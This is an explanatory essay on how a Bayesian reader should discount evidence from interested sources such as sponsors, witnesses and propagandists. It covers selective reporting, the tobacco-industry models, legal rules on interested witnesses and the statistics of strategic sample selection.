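# Whether rational agents should discount evidence from interested funders and sources

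## What does it mean to discount evidence from an interested source?

An interested source is a person or organization that produces, funds or passes on evidence about a question and gains if others believe a particular answer. Examples include a drug company that pays for trials of its own drug, a witness who collects money if one side wins a lawsuit, and an AI company that publishes safety tests of its own model. Readers often cannot avoid such sources, because nobody else has the evidence. Drug companies, for example, typically sponsor the late-stage trials on which regulators base their approvals, according to *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence*, a draft chapter in the philosophy of science.

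Suppose a company that makes a water filter tests whether it removes lead and announces that the filter passed. A reader can respond in four ways. She can take the announcement at face value, giving it the weight she would give the same report from a laboratory with nothing to gain. She can discount it, so that it still raises her confidence in the filter, but by less. She can ignore it and leave her beliefs unchanged. Or she can count it as evidence against the filter, perhaps because she thinks a company with a good filter would have had something better to announce.

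Some of these responses are common practice in medicine. Reviewers who pool many trials into one estimate (a meta-analysis) tend not to mention conflicts of interest, although almost 70% of those trials have one. This amounts to taking the trials at face value. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis has instead called for a "rational down-adjustment of effect sizes", which is a discount. A reviewer who thinks only the best evidence should count might want to exclude the sponsored trials altogether, if there were enough others.

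### How far a report should move a belief

To compare the four responses, we need a measure of how much a report is worth as evidence. The usual measure comes from Bayesian reasoning, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities. A person's prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis before hearing the report, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. She gets from the prior to the posterior using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

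Suppose first that a laboratory with no stake in the matter studies the filter. Its study reports a positive result with probability 0.8 if the filter works and with probability 0.2 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio of a positive report is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The rule for updating is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

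posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reader with a prior of 0.5 has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying these by the positive report's likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. Counting cases gives the same result, because of 200 filters, half of them good, the laboratory would report positively on 80 of the 100 good ones and 20 of the 100 bad ones, so 80 of its 100 positive reports would be right. A negative report has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, and lowers the same reader's probability to 0.2.

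Two features of the rule matter for interested sources. First, the probability after seeing the evidence still depends on the prior. *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* puts the chance that a new treatment brings clinically significant benefits at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With a prior of 1 in 100, a likelihood ratio of 4 yields odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 0.04. Second, the strength of the evidence depends only on the likelihood ratio. If a source announces success 99% of the time whether or not a product works, its announcements provide no evidence about whether the product works.

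The four responses now differ only in the likelihood ratio that the reader gives to the company's announcement. The values in the second and fourth rows below are only illustrations.

| Response to "the filter passed" | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Take at face value | 4 | 0.80 |
| Discount | 2 | 0.67 |
| Ignore | 1 | 0.50 |
| Count against the claim | 0.5 | 0.33 |

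A discount is how much less a report moves belief when it comes from an interested source rather than a disinterested one. It applies to the change in belief, not to the belief itself. A reader who half trusts the company and therefore halves 0.8 to get 0.4 ends up with a lower belief than she started with, so she has counted a favourable report against the filter without any reason to.

A figure like 2 might come from the simplest model in *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence*, which adds one more unknown, whether the source is reliable, and averages over it. Suppose the reader thinks the company is equally likely to report the laboratory's result honestly or to announce a pass whatever the result. If the filter works, the probability of hearing "passed" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If it does not, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio is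 1.5, and the reader's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.8. If she thinks the chance of honest reporting is only one in ten, the ratio falls to about 1.07 and her belief barely changes. Blanket distrust, which gives no weight to anything from an interested source whatever its quality, is correct in this model only for a reader who is certain that the company would have announced a pass regardless.

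Suppose, in the same model, that the company announces that its filter *failed*. Only an honest company would do so, so the probability of this announcement is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the filter works and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it does not. The ratio is one quarter, the same as for the disinterested laboratory, so the reader should discount the company's reports of success but not its reports of failure.

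This arithmetic is easy, but the 0.5 is hard to determine. It is the reader's estimate of how the source behaves, and the model does not supply it.

### How an interest gets into the evidence

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or ideological stake that could influence a researcher's judgement. *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* argues that such a conflict is a possible cause of bias, not itself a bias, and that it can have good effects as well as bad ones. For example, a company with money at stake may pay for a larger and better-designed trial than a university could afford. The draft therefore describes two separate ways the conflict can affect the reported result, through the quality of the study and through distortions that no reader of the study can see. If the first effect is strong enough, a sponsored study can confirm a true hypothesis *more*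 than an unsponsored one. This happens when sponsorship makes a positive result much more likely if the treatment works and only slightly more likely if it does not.

The draft takes its list of four ways distortions enter from the health-policy researcher Joel Lexchin: fraud, poor design, inadequate analysis and selective reporting. Each affects the numbers in the filter example differently.

Fabrication is the crudest way for an interested source to mislead. The company invents the reading or never runs the test, and would have announced a pass however the filter performed.

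An interested source can influence a result through the design of the test. In drug trials, the sponsor can choose a dose or dosing interval that favors its drug, or compare the drug against a weak rival treatment. A filter company can run its test on water with very little lead in it. The readings are accurate and repeatable, but a bad filter has a good chance of passing. If the easy test passes 95% of working filters and 50% of useless ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, and a pass raises the probability that the filter works from 0.5 to only about 0.66.

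The data are real and the test may be fair, but the researcher chooses during the analysis which readings to drop as errors and which averages to compare. If she tries several analyses and keeps the one that looks best (a practice known as p-hacking), a useless filter gets several chances to pass. With two independent analyses, its chance of passing at least one would be 0.36 rather than 0.2. Two analyses of the same data would overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but she could run more than two.

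The company might still choose which results to share. It might commission several fair tests, analyse each of them properly, and publish only the ones that the filter passed. This is selective sharing, which means passing on real, unaltered results only when they favour one side. An inspector who checked every published test against its raw data would find nothing wrong. But the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 apply to a study whose result the reader would have heard either way, so they no longer apply once the company picks which results she hears. She needs the company's selection rule, the rule by which a source decides which results to share, and she may have to guess it if she doesn't know it.

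Selective sharing is the most puzzling of the four distortions and needs the most analysis. A reader who discovers fabrication can throw the data away, and a reader who sees a weak test can ask for a stronger one. She has no such complaint against a selectively shared result, because every statement in front of her is true. She may also be unable to tell from the report on a single study that the result was selected. *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* notes that one typically cannot rule out all of these distortions by reading the study and its data, and that the checklists reviewers use to score the quality of trials do not detect them either.

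### Interested witnesses in philosophy and law

The idea of a graded discount is much older than the formula for it. In *Of Miracles*, the tenth section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume held that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", including testimony. He thought people trust witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Testimony becomes suspect when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, hesitate or protest too violently, or "have an interest in what they affirm". Such circumstances may "diminish or destroy" its force. Hume thus allowed for both discounting a witness and ignoring him, depending on experience with that kind of report.

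For a long time, English common law barred witnesses who had a direct interest in the outcome rather than trust juries with that choice. By 1842 the judges themselves found the rule hard to defend, as Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows. The Lord Chancellor complained that a witness with one shilling directly at stake could not testify, while the only son of a rich old man could testify in his father's lawsuit over an estate worth £20,000 or £30,000 a year, because the son's inheritance was merely very probable. Lord Denman, who had introduced the bill to reform the rule, wanted courts to hear everyone's testimony and let the jury "estimate its value". Lord Campbell thought courts should guard against bias, and that interest mattered only as a guide to it. Hansard records that in the Commons the following year, the Solicitor-General objected that the old rule excluded interested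 witnesses just where their testimony was most wanted.

The UK Parliament's *Evidence Act 1843* ended the exclusion of interested witnesses and left it to those deciding the case to judge "the Credit of the Witnesses". It still barred the parties to the suit. Campbell had defended that bar, saying that as an arbitrator he had sometimes examined the parties and had always regretted it. Parliament nevertheless allowed parties to testify in the *Evidence Act 1851*, except for defendants in criminal trials. American federal law reached much the same position. The drafting committee's note to *Rule 601. General Rule of Competency* (1975), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, lists an interest in the litigation among the grounds of exclusion being abolished. It records one surviving exception, the state laws that stop interested parties from testifying about their dealings with someone who has since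 died and so cannot contradict them.

Lawyers have also dealt with the other half of the filter example, in which the company reports its own failure. American courts normally refuse second-hand reports of out-of-court statements. *Rule 804* of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so strongly against his own interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The US Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted transporting it and said it belonged to a man named Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only remarks that themselves damage the speaker. Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine would qualify. His naming of Williamson might well not, since it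 could have earned him a lighter sentence, and the Court observed that mixing falsehood with truth is among the most effective ways to lie. By the same reasoning, a company that admits a small fault in its filter does not make its praise of the rest more credible.

### Two intuitions

People who argue about interested sources tend to start from one of two thoughts, and both are reasonable.

The first is that facts do not depend on who reports them. If the filter removed 99% of the lead in a test, it did so whether the company or its fiercest critic paid for the test. Discounting the result because of who paid looks like attacking the speaker instead of the argument. It also seems unfair to a researcher who has done careful work. *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* calls an unqualified discount an "epistemic injustice", because it punishes studies of equal or superior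 design only for belonging to a suspect class.

The second thought is that a report tells us little if we would have heard it whether or not it was true. Hume wrote that in a country town, if two young people of equal standing see each other twice, the whole neighbourhood says they will marry. People enjoy passing on such news, so the rumour spreads whether or not the couple are engaged. A sensible person therefore waits for better evidence, without assuming that the neighbours are lying or that the couple are not engaged.

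Much of the apparent conflict goes away once one is careful about what the evidence is. The first thought concerns the test result, which is the same whoever paid. But the reader of an announcement has observed both the result and the company's choice to tell her about it, and the probability of that choice can depend a great deal on who the company is. Under the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap put forward in 1947, she should base her beliefs on everything she knows, including how the report reached her. That means using the company's test result while taking into account that the company had a reason to publish it.

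Someone who holds the first thought can accept all of this and still object that the reader guesses at the company's motives only because she has not looked at its work. On this view, if she had the protocol, the raw data and a list of every test the company ran, she would learn nothing more from the funder's name.

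## What happens when selected results are taken at face value?

One selected result taken at face value may mislead a reader only a little, but the error can grow if an interested source passes on favourable results for years, as American cigarette companies did. In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of six companies agreed to use science to counter such findings. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. By then, the companies' own research had linked smoking to health risks.

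The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described this "Tobacco Strategy" in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). It is hard to tell from history alone how much the strategy mattered, because smoking was also part of the culture and the industry gave money to politicians. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) therefore built a computer model in which they could add or remove the strategy without changing anything else.

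### Scientists, policymakers and two options

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the underlying model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to science. Scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Option A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B succeeds slightly more or slightly less than half the time, and nobody knows which. In the simulations, B is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. Every round then has three steps:

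1. Each scientist tries the option she favours a fixed number of times. Only those who try B learn anything, because everyone already knows A's success rate.
2. She shares her result, whatever it is, with her neighbours in the network. In a "cycle" she has two neighbours, and in a "complete network" everyone is her neighbour.
3. She updates her credence by Bayes' rule on her own result and her neighbours' results.

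A run ends when every scientist has a credence above 0.99 that B is better, or when all of them favour A. Once they all favour A, nobody tests B any longer, so nobody can discover the mistake. Honest scientists can therefore settle on the wrong answer after some bad luck.

Weatherall and colleagues add policymakers, who listen to some or all of the scientists but run no tests and influence nobody. The policymakers start sceptical of B, with credences spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

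To see how one study moves a policymaker, suppose that B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% of the time if it is worse, and that a study has ten trials. A study with 4 successes and 6 failures has this likelihood ratio:

(0.6⁴ × 0.4⁶) / (0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶) = (0.4 / 0.6)² = 0.44

Successes and failures cancel one for one, so only the surplus counts. Each surplus failure multiplies the odds that B is better by two thirds, and each surplus success multiplies them by 1.5. This study lowers a policymaker's credence from 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, to about 0.13. A study with 6 successes would then raise it back to 0.25.

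If B really succeeds 60% of the time, about 63% of ten-trial studies have more successes than failures, 20% are ties and 17% have more failures. A policymaker who keeps seeing all the studies becomes nearly certain of the truth. But someone can collect the misleading 17%, even though those studies were conducted honestly.

### A propagandist who forwards other people's results

The propagandist in the model wants policymakers to prefer A. He sees every scientist's results and can reach every policymaker. Weatherall and colleagues give him two strategies. In "selective sharing", he forwards only the scientists' studies that favour A. In "biased production", he runs his own studies and publishes only the ones that favour A. Biased production is also selective sharing in the broad sense, but Weatherall and colleagues use that term only for the first strategy.

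Under the first strategy, nobody falsifies data or hides a study from the scientific community, and the scientists still converge on B. Weatherall and colleagues measured the policymakers' average credence when the scientists converged, rather than how often policymakers ended up wrong. They ran each setting 1,000 times and excluded the runs in which the scientists failed to find the truth, at most a tenth of the total. Policymakers lagged slightly behind the scientists when there was no propagandist, but came close to certainty in the false answer under many settings when there was one.

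Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's credence changes from one round to the next as follows:

next credence = propagandist's factor × scientists' factor × current credence

The propagandist's factor is always below 1 and the scientists' factor is always above 1, so the outcome depends on whether the product of the two factors is above or below 1.

Suppose 20 scientists each test B ten times a round, and B succeeds 55% of the time. An average study then has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of one success, so a policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists gets a surplus of about ten successes a round. About 26% of the studies have more failures than successes, by three on average. The propagandist therefore has about five such studies to show her each round, with a combined surplus of nearly 16 failures. These failures outweigh the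 successes from her ten scientists, and she moves towards A. If she had listened to all 20, she would have moved slowly towards B.

The table uses the same arithmetic to show, for other settings, the smallest number of scientists a policymaker must listen to in order to move towards the truth on average.

| Scientists | Trials per study | B's success rate | Scientists she must hear | If she counts each study only once |
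|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.55 | 16 | 9 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.55 | 32 | 18 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.60 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.55 | 2 | 2 |

The simulations followed the same pattern. Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists, when B's advantage was larger, and when each study had more trials. If policymakers kept consulting the same number of scientists, adding scientists to the community often made their beliefs less accurate, because the additional scientists mainly gave the propagandist more chance results against B to forward.

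The last column concerns a second mistake: a policymaker who receives the same study from a scientist and the propagandist counts it as two studies. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, since repetition does make evidence more persuasive. They also reran the simulations without this double counting and found qualitatively similar results, though the propagandist was weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists. The arithmetic suggests that the difference can be large. In the first row, a policymaker who listens to half the scientists moves towards the false answer if she counts studies twice and towards the truth if she does not.

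How long the scientists take to agree also matters. Zollman found that scientists who share results with fewer colleagues often do better, because they take longer to agree and are less likely to abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. But a longer debate also gives the propagandist more rounds to influence policymakers. When B succeeded 55% of the time and studies had five trials, policymakers did better with a complete network of scientists, who agreed quickly. When B succeeded 70% of the time and studies had 20 trials, the scientists influenced policymakers more than the propagandist did, and policymakers did better with the slower cycle.

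Selective reporting can slow learning even when it serves no one's interest. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policymakers' only source and tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, because results favouring B are stronger on average, but much more slowly. With ten trials per study and a success rate of 0.55, successes outnumber failures by an average of about 0.5 across the journalist's two reports, compared with 2 across two studies picked at random.

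### Why many small studies help the propagandist

Under biased production, the propagandist pays for his own trials. He uses the same methods as the scientists but publishes only the studies that happen to favour A. Having more scientists now helps policymakers, because he no longer uses the scientists' results as material. A bigger budget helps him, but his success also depends heavily on how he divides it.

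Suppose he can run 1,000 trials of B, which succeeds 55% of the time. Someone who saw all the trials would expect 100 more successes than failures, which is overwhelming evidence for B. The table shows what he can expect to publish instead.

| Trials per study | Studies run | Studies favouring A | Surplus of failures published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 8 |
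| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0007 | less than 0.01 |

In a large study, lucky and unlucky trials mostly cancel out before the propagandist can choose among them. If he runs each trial as a separate study, he can publish only the failures. A policymaker who saw only his 450 reports of failure, all of them true, would think that B never works. In the simulations, a propagandist who could run 50 trials misled policymakers more the smaller he made his studies, and misled nobody when he ran a few large ones.

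The same thing happens when the propagandist forwards the scientists' work. Weatherall and colleagues divided 100 trials a round among different numbers of scientists. When a propagandist was present, policymakers did worse as the studies got smaller; otherwise, the split made no difference. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones, and that scientists who run small studies combine their results before publishing.

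Larger studies do not always thwart the propagandist. When B's advantage is around one in a thousand, the chance that a study favours A rises with the number of trials across all the study sizes that Weatherall and colleagues examined. This is partly because small studies often end in ties, which are useless to him.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selectively forwarding other people's results is often more effective than producing biased research, particularly when a large community is working on a hard problem with small studies. Forwarding results costs little, and readers cannot dismiss the studies as industry research. A company can also fund honest scientists whose methods already favour its conclusion.

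### Where the face-value assumption enters

All these results depend on how policymakers respond to the propagandist. When he forwards a study with four successes in ten trials, the policymaker multiplies her odds by 0.44, just as she would if a scientist had sent it. Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, identifies this as a general feature of two-option models, in which people evaluate a finding they receive as though they had produced it themselves.

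The policymaker is right to take the scientists' results at face value, because they share everything. Even for the propagandist's study, 0.44 is the right figure when that study is considered alone, since it did have 4 successes. Her mistake is to conclude nothing from the studies he did not forward, which were about 15 of the 20 he looked at in the example with a success rate of 0.55. A reader who conditioned on his selection rule would count their absence as evidence for B.

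The policymaker also cannot become suspicious, because she never considers that a source might be filtering results. Suppose B were the worse option and succeeded only 45% of the time. An honest source's ten-trial studies would favour A only about half the time, so the probability of ten studies in a row favouring A would be about 1 in 1,000. The propagandist's results favour A every time, and she still does not notice. In earlier work, Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner let readers use statistics of this kind to spot a biased colleague.

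Weatherall and colleagues claim that the Tobacco Strategy can succeed "even when policy makers rationally update on all evidence available to them". They do not argue at length for their assumption that policymakers take the propagandist's results at face value, but it is enough for their aim, which is to show that selection could have misled the public without fraud or bad science. In their conclusion, they accept that policymakers might adjust their updating rule to allow for filtered evidence, an idea they credit to David Manheim and leave to future work.

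They also give two reasons to think a sceptical reader would struggle. Propagandists are often credentialed scientists, or pass for them, so a reader may not know whom to discount. And O'Connor and Weatherall found in 2017 that some reasonable-looking rules for handling unreliable sources can split a community into lasting, opposed camps.

In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023) made the same modelling choice for science journalism. In one version, journalists report only extreme events, such as unusually hot days, and readers estimate the usual range as if the reported days were a fair sample. They say they aim to show how such selection can mislead "otherwise ideal learners".

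The policymakers are "otherwise" rational in that their credences obey the laws of probability and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the possibilities they consider. The same method would lead them to the truth if all the evidence reached them unfiltered. A reader with no reason to suspect filtering could hardly be expected to do more.

A doctor who knew in 1954 that her pamphlet came from the cigarette companies' committee would violate the principle of total evidence if she updated as the policymakers in the simulations do, because she would be ignoring what she knew about how the results were selected. The simulations show what happens to readers who are unaware of the selection or disregard it, so we can't infer from them whether a fully rational reader would be fooled.

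In their book *The Misinformation Age* (2019), O'Connor and Weatherall drew the broader lesson that "Individually rational agents can form groups that are not rational at all" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Review* of the book). This fits the scientists who all give up on B too early, since each responds sensibly to the results she has seen. It fits the policymakers less well. A single policymaker alone with the propagandist would make the same mistake, so the fault lies in how she reads his evidence rather than in the group.

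### Selected evidence in a richer model

In the two-option model, every study addresses the same question and the results differ only by chance. Scientists usually have several kinds of evidence, which bear on each other as well as on the hypothesis. *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (Schöppl 2025) simulates industry influence in such a setting, using a framework introduced in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad et al. 2023).

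Suppose the hypothesis is that a patient has lung cancer. The evidence consists of separate facts, such as whether she smokes and whether her X-ray is abnormal. A Bayesian network, a diagram showing how facts influence one another and with what probabilities, determines how strongly each fact supports the hypothesis. Every agent knows the whole network. Agents investigate facts, tell their contacts what they find, and update by Bayes' rule.

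Schöppl adds two kinds of industry agent. "Obfuscating" agents investigate whatever they expect to be least informative. In the cancer example, they would ask whether the patient had recently visited Asia, which is relevant to tuberculosis but not, by itself, to cancer. "Misleading" agents share only true facts that support the wrong conclusion. If the patient has cancer but is not short of breath, they report that she is breathing normally. If she has both cancer and tuberculosis, they can report the tuberculosis, which makes cancer seem less likely by offering another explanation for her abnormal X-ray.

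The simulations used an abstract network with nine facts, three of them uninformative on their own. Each run had 30 agents, with two contacts each on average. In the runs with industry influence, a quarter of the agents were industry agents. Schöppl measured error as the distance between an agent's belief and the belief that someone who knew all nine facts would hold, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

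Without industry agents, the average error started at about one third and had mostly disappeared after 60 to 70 steps. Obfuscating agents increased error and disagreement from about step 10, and a small effect remained at step 100. Misleading agents roughly doubled the error between steps 10 and 50, and the relative gap then widened, even though in about a fifth of the runs they had nothing to share because no fact happened to be misleading. These averages include the industry agents' own beliefs, so they do not isolate the harm to everyone else.

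One run shows why agreement can be a poor sign of truth. The hypothesis was true, but two of the nine facts pointed against it. The misleading agents spread those two facts quickly, and at first the whole community agreed on the wrong answer. The other seven facts reached everyone later.

Schöppl describes the setting as a best case. There are only nine facts, so industry agents cannot keep producing new misleading ones, and each fact they share fills a gap in what the others know. Selective sharing therefore only delays the agents in reaching the truth. In the two-option model, the propagandist never runs out of stray misleading results and can keep policymakers misled for as long as the research continues.

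Schöppl's agents do not allow for selection either. When an agent hears a fact, she correctly works out what it implies about every other fact in the network, but the network does not include who shared the fact or why. Assaad and colleagues left how agents model one another to future extensions of the framework. Misleading industry agents share a fact only when it points away from the truth, so an agent who could recognise one and knew its selection rule could conclude the opposite after a single message. The propagandist in the two-option model reveals much less, because he argues for A whether or not A is better.

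## How should a reader update who knows that results were selected?

The policymakers in the tobacco model asked only how probable each study's result was under each hypothesis. A reader who knows about the selection must also ask how probable it was that the source would share that result. If a hypothesis H is true, the probability that the source shows her result r is a product of two factors:

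P(source shares result r | H) = P(source obtains r | H) × P(source shares r | it obtained r)

The second factor is the selection rule. Conditioning on selection means working out the whole product under each hypothesis and taking the ratio.

Selective reporting makes a reported pass weaker evidence only when the water-filter company can try more than once. Suppose the company runs exactly one test, announces a pass, and would have hidden a failure. The test passes 80% of working filters and 20% of useless ones, so the likelihood ratio of the announcement is (0.8 × 1) / (0.2 × 1) = 4, the same as for a disinterested laboratory. The company's rule changes only what the reader can infer when it announces nothing, which is that the filter failed.

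### A company that tests until it passes

Suppose the company will run up to two independent tests. It stops as soon as the filter passes one, announces the pass, and never mentions a failure. A working filter fails both tests with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the company announces a pass for 96% of working filters. A useless filter fails both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the company announces a pass for 36% of useless ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.96 / 0.36, or about 2.7. The table extends this calculation to companies willing to run more tests, with a reader who knows the rule and has a prior of 0.5.

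| Most tests it will run | Announces a pass if filter works | Announces a pass if filter is useless | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.50 | almost 0 |

The selection that makes an announcement weaker evidence also makes silence stronger evidence. Silence from the two-test company has a likelihood ratio of 0.04 / 0.64, or 1/16, because it means that neither test produced a result to announce.

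Counting cases shows why a reader should make both changes. Of 200 filters, half of them good, the two-test company announces passes for 96 good ones and 36 bad ones, and says nothing about the other 4 good ones and 64 bad ones. A reader who knows the company's rule gives each announced filter a 0.73 probability of being good and each unannounced one 0.06. Averaged over all 200 filters, her belief is 0.5, the same as her prior, and the company cannot raise that average by choosing what to share. A reader who takes announcements at face value and learns nothing from silence gives them 0.8 and 0.5, for an average of 0.70, though only half the filters are good.

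Small differences in the rule matter. If the company always runs two tests and announces every pass, a single announced pass means that the other test failed. The ratio is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the reader should not update. If the company announces two passes, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16.

A reader can also infer too much from silence. The ratio of 1/16 applies if the company certainly tested the filter. If she thinks there is an even chance that it did, and that whether it tested is unrelated to the filter's quality, silence has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52 for a working filter and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.82 for a useless one. Her belief that the filter works then falls from 0.5 to 0.39 instead of 0.06. The ratio for an announced pass stays at 2.7, since the company must have tested the filter to announce one.

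### Reading the propagandist's reports backwards

By the same reasoning, a propagandist's reports against an option can be evidence for it. In the model of Weatherall and colleagues, he forwards only studies in which the new option, B, succeeds less than half the time. Suppose that scientists have run 100 studies of ten trials each, and that B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. The propagandist should then have about 17 studies to forward if B is better and about 63 if it is worse. A reader who knows the total number of studies and receives 17 adverse reports can conclude that B is almost certainly better. If she considered only the number of reports, it would favour B until it reached about 38.

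Each study he withholds had at least five successes. That result has a probability of 0.83 if B is better and 0.37 if B is worse, so each withheld study multiplies the odds on B by about 2.3. Together, the 83 withheld studies easily outweigh the 17 that arrived.

But this depends on knowing the total number of studies. If B is worse and there are only 27 studies, the propagandist would also have about 17 to forward. Suppose the reader receives 17 reports that are typical of a better B: eleven studies with four successes, five with three, and one with two. A reader who starts from even odds should reach very different conclusions depending on what they know about the total.

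| What the reader assumes | Odds after the same 17 reports |
|---|---|
| Nobody selected the reports | about 280 million to 1 against B |
| He selected them from 27 studies | about 77,000 to 1 against B |
| He selected them from 100 studies | more than 10²¹ to 1 for B |
| The total is 27 or 100, with equal probability | about 18 to 1 for B |

In the last row the reader assigns probabilities to what she does not know and averages over them. The number of reports alone would leave her slightly against B, because 17 reports are a little more probable from 27 studies of a bad option than from 100 studies of a good one. But B lost narrowly in the reports she received, and this outweighs the count. If B is better, two thirds of the studies with fewer than five successes have exactly four, compared with 40% if B is worse. A narrow loss reported by someone who reports every loss is therefore mild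 evidence for B.

Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, make the general point that different selection rules leave published results with differently shaped distributions. As the literature grows, a scientist can therefore learn both the rule and the truth if she is sufficiently open-minded about her colleagues' habits, but generally not if her prior rules out the actual form of selection. The propagandist's reader would have this problem if the propagandist also quietly held back the narrow defeats. She would then receive only studies with three successes or fewer, and if she still believed that he forwarded every defeat, she would count each of them against B.

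### Why the number of tests is worth knowing

A reader of the filter company's announcement can average over the unknown number of tests too. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the company was prepared to run one, two or five. The average probability of an announced pass is 0.92 for a working filter and 0.41 for a useless one, which gives a ratio of 2.2. She should average the probabilities before dividing. Averaging the three ratios would give 2.7, which is too high, because announced passes for useless filters come disproportionately from companies prepared to run five tests.

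Her guess about the number of tests may also have to depend on whether the filter works, because a company that suspects its filter is bad might plan more of them. If makers of working filters test once and makers of useless ones test up to five times, the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.67, or about 1.2.

A register that lists every test before anyone knows the result would make these guesses unnecessary. In the earlier example, the company that runs up to two tests makes 132 announcements in 200 cases. In 100 of them the filter passed at the first attempt, and 80 of those filters work. In the other 32 the filter passed only at the second attempt, and 16 of those work. A register would let the reader give a first-time pass its full ratio of 4 and a second-time pass no weight, instead of giving every announcement the same ratio of 2.7. The register does not need to contain the results, since she can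 infer the failure from the company's silence about the first test. But it must be complete, because an unregistered trial run would restore the original problem.

Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, write out the likelihood for both situations. When preregistration reveals that an unpublished study exists, the study enters the calculation through the probability, under each hypothesis, that its result would have gone unpublished. When readers see only the published studies, they have to use the probability of a result *among published results*:

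P(result | published, H) = P(result | H) × P(published | result) / P(published | H)

If studies of a useless treatment are rarely published, the few that are published are an unusual group, and the denominator in the formula corrects for this.

### When a selected result is worth more than a random one

In the cases so far, selection has made good news less informative, but *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that it can make good news more informative when results are measurements instead of passes and failures. In the paper's basic model, an evaluator must decide, for example, whether to approve a product. She sees one number, the product's true quality plus random noise. This is either a random measurement or the highest of several that the source took. She knows which, and how many measurements the source took.

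Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten measurements is too high by 1.54 on average, but the evaluator can subtract that. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only 0.59, so the highest of ten is a more precise guide to quality than one measurement taken at random. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, selection harms the evaluator because it raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.24.

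Extreme readings bunch together when the noise distribution has a thin tail and scatter when it has a thick one. The dividing line is the Gumbel distribution, for which taking the highest of k measurements adds a constant and leaves the spread unchanged. If F is the probability that the noise falls below a given level, more selection helps the evaluator when log(−log F) is concave and harms her when it is convex, in every decision where higher quality favours a higher action. With normal noise, she would learn the quality exactly in the limit as the number of hidden measurements grew.

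A hostile source that shows the *lowest* measurement can be informative for the same reason. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that showing the highest and showing the lowest cannot both be worse than showing one at random. Showing one random measurement is equivalent to taking two and tossing a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower. Telling the evaluator how the coin fell reveals which kind of selection was used, and that only adds information.

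A researcher who knows how each patient would fare untreated might put the healthiest in the treatment group and give the sickest no treatment. If the noise is normally distributed, an evaluator who knows the researcher did this can learn more than from a properly randomised trial. This assumes that she also knows the distribution of patients' health and how many patients the researcher chose from, and that the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

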